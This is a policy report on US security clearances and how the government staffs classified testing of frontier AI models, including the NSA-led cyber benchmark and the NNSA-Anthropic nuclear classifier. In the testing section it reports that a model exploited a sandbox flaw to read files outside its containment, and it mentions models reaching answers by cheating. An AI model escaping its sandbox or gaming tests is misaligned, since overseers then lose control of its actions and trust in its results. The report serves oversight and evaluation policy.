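# Security clearances and the rebuilding of classified AI testing in the US government

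## How US security clearances work

A security clearance is the US government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information, which it keeps secret because its release would harm national security. Millions of soldiers, civil servants and employees of private contractors hold one. A very small number of them test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. Some of those tests draw on secret intelligence about real threats, and only people with clearances can write, run or judge them. A presidential order of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process that companies can use to assess their models' advanced cyber abilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

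The clearance system partly determines how fast the government can staff this work and replace people who leave. A fictional example helps distinguish the system's terms. Ana Ruiz is a machine-learning engineer and US citizen who has never worked for the government. CAISSI, the Commerce Department center that tests frontier models (called CAISI until autumn 2026), wants her to use intelligence about how foreign hackers operate to write questions for a classified cyber test.

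### Levels, and what each one opens

Officials classify information by the harm its release would do. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) defines Confidential information as information whose release would damage national security. Releasing Secret information would cause "serious damage", and releasing Top Secret information would cause "exceptionally grave damage". A clearance is named for the highest level it covers, and it also covers the levels below. The agency that owns a piece of information chooses its level, and agencies don't always choose the same way, so a reader could need different clearances for two agencies' similar reports on the same hackers.

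Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence about sources and methods, which agencies keep in separately controlled compartments, usually at the Top Secret level. "Top Secret/SCI" means Top Secret eligibility plus access to one or more compartments. Special access programs restrict access to particular projects in a similar way. Both carry stricter standards than other information at the same level, and the owner of the information can add conditions. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a polygraph examination and a bar on people with foreign-born relatives as common conditions. That bar could exclude many AI specialists who are US citizens.

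The Department of Energy runs a parallel system because it guards nuclear weapons information, legally termed Restricted Data. The term covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, as defined in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations). The department calls its clearances "access authorizations" and issues two types, L and Q. An L requires roughly the same investigation as a Secret clearance, and a Q requires the same one as a Top Secret clearance. Q holders can see Top Secret information if their job calls for it.

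The one exception to this match is Secret Restricted Data, which requires a Q because the department treats Restricted Data as more sensitive than other information at the same level. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the same rule. Its *Access permitted under "Q" or "L" access authorization* lets an L holder read most other kinds of information at the Secret level, but Restricted Data only at the Confidential level. If Ruiz moved from the cyber test to a test on nuclear weapons, an L would not give her access to the Secret weapons files.

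The depth of the background check follows the same grouping. A government fact sheet, *Personnel Vetting Basics*, puts Secret and L in the Moderate investigation tier and Top Secret, SCI and Q in the High tier. Agencies are still moving to these tiers from an older set of five.

| Authorization | What it can open | Investigation tier |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Secret and Confidential information | Moderate |
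| L | Secret and Confidential information, plus Confidential Restricted Data | Moderate |
| Top Secret | Information up to Top Secret | High |
| Top Secret/SCI | Information up to Top Secret, plus the compartments to which an agency has admitted the holder | High |
| Q | Information up to Top Secret, plus Secret and Confidential Restricted Data | High |

### Eligibility, access and need to know

The rules distinguish eligibility from access, though in everyday speech Ruiz either has a clearance or does not. Eligibility means the government trusts her up to a given level, and access means she may see particular information. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), published in the Federal Register, allows access only if an agency has found the person eligible after an investigation, the person has a need to know, and the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

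If an official finds Ruiz eligible for Top Secret, she still can't read classified material right away. According to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a guide from the research organization RAND (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), she must also sign the agreement and attend any security briefing the job requires, and an agency must have sponsored her for a post that involves classified work. She also needs a "need to know", which under the executive order means that someone who already holds the information has judged that she requires that specific material for an official task. An intelligence officer might give her the reports on one hacking group, because her questions concern its methods, but withhold the file on another. The officer has a duty to check her need to know and to challenge requests that look unfounded, however high her clearance.

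Many people who are eligible for access to classified information do not have it. Agencies limit the number who can see classified data, and some vet an employee for a sensitive post well before deciding that the work requires access. *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* (Aftergood, 2021) reports from the government's annual count that about 4.2 million people were eligible in fiscal 2019, but only about two-thirds of them had access. A count of cleared staff can therefore overstate how many could begin work on a classified test.

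Access also ends when the need for it ends. If CAISSI moves Ruiz to an unclassified project, she loses access but keeps her eligibility. If she resigns, security staff debrief her and remove her access, while her eligibility stays on record. The U.S. Army's *Security Clearances* describes this process for its own people. The eligibility record does not stay usable indefinitely.

People have more protection against losing eligibility than against losing access. An agency that denies or revokes eligibility must normally give written reasons, let the person bring a lawyer, and offer an appeal to a panel of at least three members. But under Executive Order 12968, an agency's decision that someone no longer needs access is conclusive. A manager can therefore take a tester off classified work by reassigning them, without a hearing or any finding against them.

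An agency also cannot freely clear people in case they prove useful. The order prohibits eligibility "in excess of actual requirements" and, for most agencies, allows it only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need". The word "foreseeable" leaves some room to clear people ahead of time. The order also lets an agency clear a specialist for a single classified project, with a fixed end date and access limited to that project. But clearing a large group of AI experts with no planned work would be hard to justify under the order.

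### Sponsorship and citizenship

Ruiz could not have applied for a clearance on her own before CAISSI recruited her, because only a sponsoring agency can start the process. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government will not request or pay for an investigation until the person has been offered a position that requires one. Ruiz therefore receives a conditional job offer first, and then the forms. The Department of Energy even forbids its contractors from requiring that job applicants already have a clearance.

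A private employer can sponsor a worker for a clearance when it has a government contract that requires classified work. But under the contractor rules in the eCFR, neither the company nor its staff may have access to classified information until the government has approved the company itself, a decision commonly known as a facility clearance. An AI start-up without one cannot get its engineers into a classified test.

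A cleared person still cannot work without approved buildings and computers. Another eCFR rule, for example, requires contractors to keep classified material in approved safes, vaults or specially built storage areas. Ruiz's test must also run on a network authorized for classified data. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* that a June 2026 policy made the director of the National Security Agency the national manager for such "national security systems".

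Eligibility for access to classified information is generally limited to US citizens. As an exception, an agency with "compelling reasons" may give a foreign national with special expertise limited access for a specific project. The person can see only information that the United States would release to their own country, and investigators must be able to cover the previous ten years of their life. For contractors' staff, the permit is called a Limited Access Authorization. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the main federal investigator, sets out the terms in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. The permit goes no higher than Secret, DCSA cancels it when the project finishes, and it does not count as eligibility.

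The employer must first obtain either an export license or a written decision that the information may be released to a foreigner. Investigators then carry out the same check as for Top Secret, even though the access goes no higher than Secret. If Ruiz were Canadian, she might be able to help with a Secret test built on material that the US shares with Canada, but she could not work on a Top Secret/SCI test.

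The citizenship rule matters more in AI than in most fields. According to *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report by the legal research group LawAI on bringing outside experts into government during an AI crisis, the rule excludes a "significant portion" of the AI experts who work in America.

### Who decides what

The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, sets the rules for clearances across the government as Security Executive Agent. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, says the role includes overseeing investigations, decisions and polygraphs at every agency and issuing uniform policies for them. In November 2026, Clayton was due to take temporary charge of the White House cyber office on top of his intelligence and AI duties (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

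Ruiz's sponsoring agency, rather than the director, decides how much damage someone in her position could do. That determines the depth of the investigation, which the agency normally pays for. DCSA then collects the facts. It performs about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to GAO, and about two dozen other agencies, including several intelligence organizations, do the rest. Investigators check the questionnaire Ruiz filled in, consult records, and may interview her and people who know her well. They then write a report, which does not recommend whether she should pass or fail.

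An adjudicator reads it and decides. Adjudicators at all agencies work from the same 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, money troubles, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Very little disqualifies a person automatically. Walsh and colleagues stress the "whole person" approach, in which the adjudicator weighs how serious and how recent a problem was and what has changed since. That is an accurate picture of the method, but the standard underneath is a demanding one: the executive order tells adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so a tie goes against the applicant. (Whether Ruiz is suitable for federal employment at all is a separate decision, and she could fail it with no clearance problem.)

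GAO found that most agencies adjudicate clearances for their own employees. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that DCSA makes 85 percent of the government's clearance decisions. Its share is so large because it adjudicates for the Department of Defense, which has an enormous cleared workforce. For Ruiz, at the Commerce Department, DCSA would usually investigate and her own department would decide. For a tester on a Defense Department contract, DCSA would do both.

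### Continuous vetting

Before the change to continuous vetting, which was under way in 2021, investigators repeated their work every ten years for people with a Secret clearance and every five years for people with Top Secret (Vergun, 2021, *All DOD personnel now receive continuous security vetting*). An arrest or a ruinous debt could go unnoticed for years, until the next investigation.

The replacement is continuous vetting, which runs automated checks for as long as a person is enrolled. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting* says the checks cover criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records. If police arrested Ruiz, the system could raise an alert without waiting for a scheduled review. Staff would first decide whether the alert was valid and worth pursuing. Investigators and adjudicators would then gather the facts and either work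 with her on the problem or, in some cases, suspend or revoke her clearance. DCSA used continuous vetting for about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in fiscal 2025.

At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations, with a few limited exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council is the interagency body that runs the reform. Contractors' staff now submit an updated questionnaire every five years instead, under a change DCSA (2026) announced in May. National security staff are already enrolled in the automated checks, and the council is still enrolling people in less sensitive jobs. It rated its own progress on managing risk "poor" and blamed delays in improving continuous vetting.

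## Who runs the government's classified AI tests, and what has been lost

CAISSI may want to hire Ana Ruiz, who would write questions for a classified cyber test, but it does not lead that test. The presidential order of June 2026 gave that job to three other agencies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cyber defense, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Restoring the government's classified testing therefore requires knowing how much of it CAISSI did and how much the other agencies have taken over.

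### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the center as the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Kelly's *U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), a presentation she gave as the institute's director, described a plan for a "new government capability to directly test frontier models", starting with abilities that could threaten national security.

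The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The institute survived, and that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the center industry's main contact in government for testing. The center was to "lead unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that may endanger national security, and to coordinate with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies.

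CAISI was renamed for the second time in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its remit barely changed. NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks as part of the center's work, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

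On the most dangerous subjects, CAISI's formal lead has covered only unclassified tests, which limits how much classified testing it could have lost. Its remit does not bar it from classified work. The remit also tells the center to help other agencies carry out evaluations, and some of its other duties, such as comparing American and foreign models, are not limited to unclassified work. The center's lead has no basis in statute, so an administration can change it without asking Congress.

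### What the center could do by May 2026

The center depended on partners for classified work. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to contribute experts and technical infrastructure, develop new tests together, and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and conventional military abilities. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part.

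Through TRAINS, the center could work with people who already handled classified information. A CAISI engineer might know how to get the best performance out of a model, while a weapons scientist at an Energy Department laboratory could judge whether its answers were dangerous. But the taskforce only let agencies share these people, who stayed on their own agencies' payrolls.

The center was also gaining access to more models. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on May 5, 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before public release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do even where it would normally refuse. By May 5 the center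 had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

It is not known how many of the 40 were classified. NIST said that the new agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further and reported that the testing would take place in such environments. NIST's wording is the safer guide. It establishes that the companies had accepted classified testing, which was a real gain, but not that any had happened. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the agreements, though this doesn't mean the agreements ended.

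The center did all this on very little money. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the year's total at about $15 million by counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. It also reports that the British institute had more than three times the staff. Even so, many in Washington thought the center had some of the best technical people in government, including Paul Christiano, then its head of AI safety, who had earlier led model alignment work at OpenAI.

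### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 sets up the classified test and a voluntary program around it. The order does not mention CAISSI.

As a first step, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to create "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They must consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, but the order gives CAISSI itself no role.

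Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

In the last step, developers may ask the government to determine whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. They may also help choose those partners. The 30 days are therefore counted back from the first release to outside partners, which can come well before public release. The order also rules out any mandatory license or permit for new models.

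An earlier draft would have set the window at 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Trump refused to sign that draft in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. David Sacks, a White House adviser, welcomed the shorter window because companies could comply without delaying releases. The shorter window means cleared testers must be in place before the model arrives. If Ruiz were still waiting for her first clearance on day one, she would almost certainly miss the whole review.

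The program is only partly voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the label, which is based on a secret test that the company cannot see or contest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outside expert can catch mistakes because the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) act as independent assessors.

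Some secrecy in these tests is hard to avoid. A public test built on intelligence about foreign hackers would reveal to those hackers what the US knows, and developers could train their models on the questions. These are reasons to keep the questions classified, but they are weaker reasons for having no qualified outsider, even one with a clearance, check the results.

Much about the program remains hidden. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News (2026). Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". The administration told developers in August that the program would exclude open-weight models, whose inner settings anyone can download and modify. Nextgov/FCW's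 *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that the timing was awkward because the national cyber director was promoting American open-source AI to the world on the same day.

It is also unclear whether the testing has begun. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a conference in August that "we want access to all the models" and that the agency was talking to the leading developers. But Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that his remarks did not establish whether the early-access program was fully running, and he did not say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model.

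### What changed at CAISSI

The center's leadership was unstable before the order. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributed the move partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, cited public reporting that the White House forced out Fall as well as Burns, and asked why. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only on June 30, also became the center's acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but had not done so by early November.

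A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public gets to see. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

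Since the pause began, the center has published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, according to NIST's list of its output. The list also includes draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a person with a task.

The pause seems to have affected reports on American models most. In July the center and its British counterpart published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compares the Chinese model with its strongest American rivals but does not name those rivals. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so at least until July the center still had privileged access to American systems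 and was taking part in serious cyber testing. Khanna also notes that the reports on Chinese models no longer cover propaganda and censorship.

The center's independence is also in question. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and informal reporting makes political interference harder to detect because there is no public rule about who can change a report.

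People have also left, but the Associated Press doesn't say how many or what their jobs were. Some may have been administrators or standards writers who never needed a clearance.

### Whether the capacity disappeared or moved

One reading of these events is that the government moved the work to agencies better equipped for it. The NSA already employs cleared staff, runs classified networks and gathers much of the intelligence that a realistic cyber test would use. It had belonged to TRAINS since 2024. In April 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), it was one of the few agencies with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had held back because of the model's hacking abilities. By August the NSA was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of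 China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If Ruiz wrote her questions at the NSA, her colleagues could show her the reports on foreign hackers without first arranging access for another department's staff.

Even some of CAISSI's supporters accept part of this argument. In a letter to two White House officials, Republican senator Budd (2026) calls the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and critical to the problem. But he wants the two organizations to work together, and asks the White House to let CAISSI continue its work and publish as much of it as possible. He argues that open findings help outside researchers and American companies, which the NSA's secret assessments cannot easily do.

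On the other reading, the government lost testing expertise that the NSA cannot simply take over. Measuring a model's limits is different from using it to find holes in a network. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability and notice when it reaches the right answer by cheating, a problem on which CAISI's staff have published research. The NSA may have people who can do this, but it has not shown publicly that it does. CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the benchmark, did not have Mythos Preview in April. The Congressional Research Service found that the order left unclear what resources the benchmark would get and which organizations should do the technical work.

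CAISSI also had relationships with the companies. When it announced the May agreements, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called it the right home in government for evaluation, and OpenAI has since urged policymakers to give it more money and support. The NSA has a more difficult relationship with at least one developer, Anthropic. Its parent department, Defense, is in a legal fight with Anthropic over restrictions on military uses of the company's models, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a separate dispute over export controls.

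The order also covers only cyber abilities, which are just part of the center's work. It did not move responsibility for testing whether models can help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Classified work on those subjects still depends on the Energy Department's laboratories and the other TRAINS members. It is not publicly known whether the taskforce has stayed active since June.

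The old arrangement had less power than the critics sometimes suggest. In June, CAISSI apparently tested Anthropic's newest model only days before the government forced it offline, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision. The same article noted that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISSI with none. CAISSI may have found less, or its findings may have stayed private. Better testers alone would also not restore trust in federal oversight of AI, which the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says is undermined by the "gutting of agencies" and the influence of outside interests.

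Authority over classified cyber testing has clearly moved to the NSA, but there is no public evidence that staff moved with it. CAISSI has lost a permanent director and some staff, and it says much less publicly about American models, but it has kept its remit and at least some of its testing. The NSA has the cleared workforce and the legal role, though no one outside the agency can confirm that it has yet tested any unreleased model on the benchmark.

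"Restoring" can therefore mean two different projects. The first, returning CAISSI to its state in May 2026, would bring back a small center that led unclassified tests and had companies' consent to take part in classified ones. That would mainly require a director, money and permission to publish. In late June, the House science committee took up a bill that would raise the center's funding to $20 million, and a broader draft bill would authorize $100 million. The second project, building a strong classified testing team, would go beyond anything CAISSI is publicly known to have had, and much of the team would probably sit at the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories.

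### The missing count of cleared testers

The size of the loss depends on how many cleared people test AI models. No agency appears to have published that figure, whether CAISI, the NSA, an Energy Department laboratory or CISA. The government's overall clearance totals cannot be used to work it out, because they do not separate AI testers from everyone else. A laboratory's count of Q clearance holders would not help either, since most of them have probably never tested a model.

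An inventory would have to start from individual people and posts. It would need to record access as well as eligibility, and enough about each person's work to show whether they could run a test.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Employer and sponsoring agency | Access depends on a particular job, and TRAINS members lend people across agencies, so two agencies could count one person twice |
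| Eligibility level | A person with Secret or L eligibility cannot work on a Top Secret test |
| Current access, including compartments and Restricted Data | Many eligible people have no access at present |
| Subject and role | A cyber specialist cannot replace a nuclear one, and writing questions takes different skills from running a model |
| Share of working time spent on AI tests | Ten people who each give a tenth of their time amount to one full-time tester |
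| Approved workspace and computers | A cleared tester cannot start work without a classified network that can run the model |
| Departures, with dates and last role | Only the loss of people who did classified testing reduces that capacity directly |

The inventory would also need to count cleared testers on at least two dates. Comparing a count from early May 2026, when the center announced its agreements, with a current one would show whether testers had left the government, moved to another agency or stayed where they were. The NSA's entries would probably be classified, but the agencies could still give the full count to their congressional oversight committees and publish totals for CAISI and CISA.

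## Which parts of testing a frontier model need cleared people

A classified test of an AI model includes plenty of unclassified work. An engineer can build the software that runs the test, and a statistician can plan how many attempts the model should get, without learning any secrets. People need a clearance only if they will see classified questions, answers or results, or work on the classified computers where the test runs. No agency appears to have published a list of its testing posts with the clearance each requires, so the levels given here are inferences from the clearance rules and from evaluations that companies and agencies have described in public.

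### The eight steps of an evaluation

An evaluation begins with choosing a threat. For Ana Ruiz's cyber test, intelligence analysts might suggest a foreign group that breaks into power companies. The analysts need Top Secret/SCI clearances because much of what they know about the group comes from secret sources. Officials could pick a similar threat from public reports but might miss the group's newest methods.

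Ruiz then writes the tasks. She can build most of a simulated power company's network from ordinary commercial software without a clearance, but she needs one to add the group's secret methods. Tasks based on Secret reports require a Secret clearance, and tasks based on compartmented intelligence require Top Secret/SCI.

Next, the team establishes the correct answers. This is often easy in cyber tests, because the testers can hide a file on the target machine and check whether the model retrieves it. For a question about weapons design, someone with a Q clearance has to confirm the answer.

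The fourth step is to draw out the model's full ability, which testers call elicitation. A model may fail a task only because the prompt was poor or it lacked a tool. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its staff studied the model's failures, rewrote prompts, supplied software tools and, where they could, used a version without safeguards. In the cyber tests, they gave it 30 attempts at each challenge. Engineers can develop these methods on unclassified problems. But they must read the questions on the classified test to study the model's failures there, so at least one of them needs a clearance at the level of that test.

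Defense One pointed out that the NSA could reach a model through a service the company controls or install a copy inside a government system. Testers can't send secret questions to a company's ordinary service, so they need a copy on a classified network. The people who administer that network need clearances even if they never read a question. Such an installation is feasible. In August 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration announced that the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network, though for research rather than testing (NNSA, 2025).

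The staff who run the test must also contain the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to hold it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. On a classified network, a similar escape could expose files that the testers have no need to see. The job therefore requires someone who has a clearance and understands AI agents, and there are probably few such people.

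Software can score many tests, but people who grade written answers need the same clearance as the person who wrote the answer key.

An analyst must then interpret the scores, which again requires a Top Secret/SCI clearance. If a model completes 60 percent of Ruiz's tasks, for example, the analyst must judge whether that would give the foreign group an ability it lacks. A statistician without a clearance could calculate the margin of error from the scores alone, provided the agency treats them as unclassified.

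Finally, the team briefs officials and the developer. Officials with the right access can hear everything, but most of the developer's engineers cannot. A cleared person has to prepare a version for those engineers, and whoever has authority over the information has to approve its release.

### How the three domains differ

| Step | Nuclear weapons | Cyber operations | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
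| Choose the threat | Q, and Top Secret/SCI for intelligence on foreign programs | Top Secret/SCI | Top Secret/SCI for intelligence on foreign programs |
| Write the tasks | Q | Top Secret/SCI for secret tools or targets, otherwise none | Usually none |
| Establish correct answers | Q | Often none | Usually none |
| Draw out full ability | None for practice, Q for the real questions | None for practice, the test's own level for the real questions | Usually none |
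| Run the test | Q | The level of the network | Usually none |
| Score it | Q | The level of the network | Usually none |
| Interpret it | Q, and Top Secret/SCI for foreign programs | Top Secret/SCI | Top Secret/SCI for foreign programs, otherwise none |
| Brief officials and the developer | Q to prepare the briefing, none to receive a releasable version | Top Secret/SCI to prepare it, none to receive a releasable version | Usually none, unless it draws on intelligence |

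Testing a model on nuclear weapons requires the most cleared staff because the law restricts the answers themselves. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes Restricted Data as "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official classifies it. On a strict reading of the law, a model that worked out a correct detail of weapons design would have produced Restricted Data, and the transcript would be classified too. An uncleared tester might not recognize that this had happened, and nobody could lawfully confirm it to them.

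A company can do part of this testing with outside experts. For its o1 model, OpenAI brought in nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects, chosen for their experience in industry and government, to question a version that had not been trained to refuse. Such experts can often tell whether a model's answers are useful, but company staff without a Q clearance cannot check the experts' judgment against the restricted answers.

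Some questions about nuclear risk can be tested without weapons secrets. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested how models advise on nuclear policy with 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, describes another approach in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). At workshops it held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, experts named theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities as the gravest outcomes. They thought a malicious actor's main obstacle was getting the material, rather than knowing how to use it. Testers could therefore check whether AI helps someone defeat a facility's security, without testing its knowledge of weapons design.

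This reduces the need for Q clearances but does not remove secrecy. The forum acknowledges that facts about facilities' weaknesses are also often sensitive or classified, and that without these facts developers struggle to design realistic tests or set meaningful risk thresholds. Its approach also does not cover the case of a government that already has nuclear material and wants help with a weapon. Only people with access to Restricted Data can properly test whether a model could give that help.

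Much of the testing for cyber operations is open. Claude Opus 4 solved 22 of the 39 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking problems. It also attacked three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines that Anthropic had developed with Carnegie Mellon University. By September 2026 the company was testing Mythos 5.1 on exercises that included the Firefox browser. None of this obviously requires a clearance. A classified test can add the government's own hacking tools, flaws it has not disclosed, and replicas of military or foreign networks. These additions may change the result, since a model that does well against ordinary software could fail against an unusual weapons system, or the reverse.

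Testing in biology and chemistry relies even more on open science. To test Opus 4, Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average, compared with 63 percent for those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Each group had only eight to ten people, and every participant made critical errors, so the trial is weak evidence about whether anyone could carry out such a plan. But it measured how much the model helped people with their plans without relying on secret intelligence.

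Anthropic withholds some of its unclassified thresholds and results in this field because they are sensitive. Clearances become necessary when officials want to know which foreign governments or groups are seeking such weapons and what obstacles they face. If intelligence showed that a group already had good scientists but lacked equipment, a model that gave excellent scientific advice might add little to the danger.

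### The nuclear agency's tests of Claude

The best-documented case of cleared testers working with a company is the partnership between Anthropic and NNSA, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* puts the start in April 2024, while its Opus 4 system card dates a formal partnership to February. The agreement may have come before the testing.

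NNSA staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The testers looked for ways people could abuse the model, for example to develop a weapon. Neither side published the findings.

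President Biden wanted to make such testing routine. His *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, issued in October 2024, gave the Energy Department 120 days to seek the ability to run "rapid systematic testing" for nuclear and radiological risks. The department was to work mainly through NNSA and coordinate closely with the AI Safety Institute and the NSA.

Anthropic ran no nuclear tests of its own. According to the Opus 4 system card, NNSA shared "only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, to protect nuclear information. Anthropic's engineers could therefore learn roughly how a model had done, but not which answers had worried the testers. That is enough to decide whether a model needs stronger protection, but it doesn't help much in building that protection.

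NNSA and Anthropic solved this problem with a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA drew up the list after a year of testing, at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations between users and Claude much as a spam filter sorts email. The classifier does not measure what Claude knows about weapons.

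Because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on invented prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples that NNSA supplied. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, and they repeated the process to improve it.

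The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were about 300 in all, the classifier missed about 11 of 220 harmful prompts and passed all 80 or so harmless ones. Eighty harmless prompts are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, because a classifier with that rate would have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of them. In ordinary use, where nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons has an innocent reason, that rate could produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

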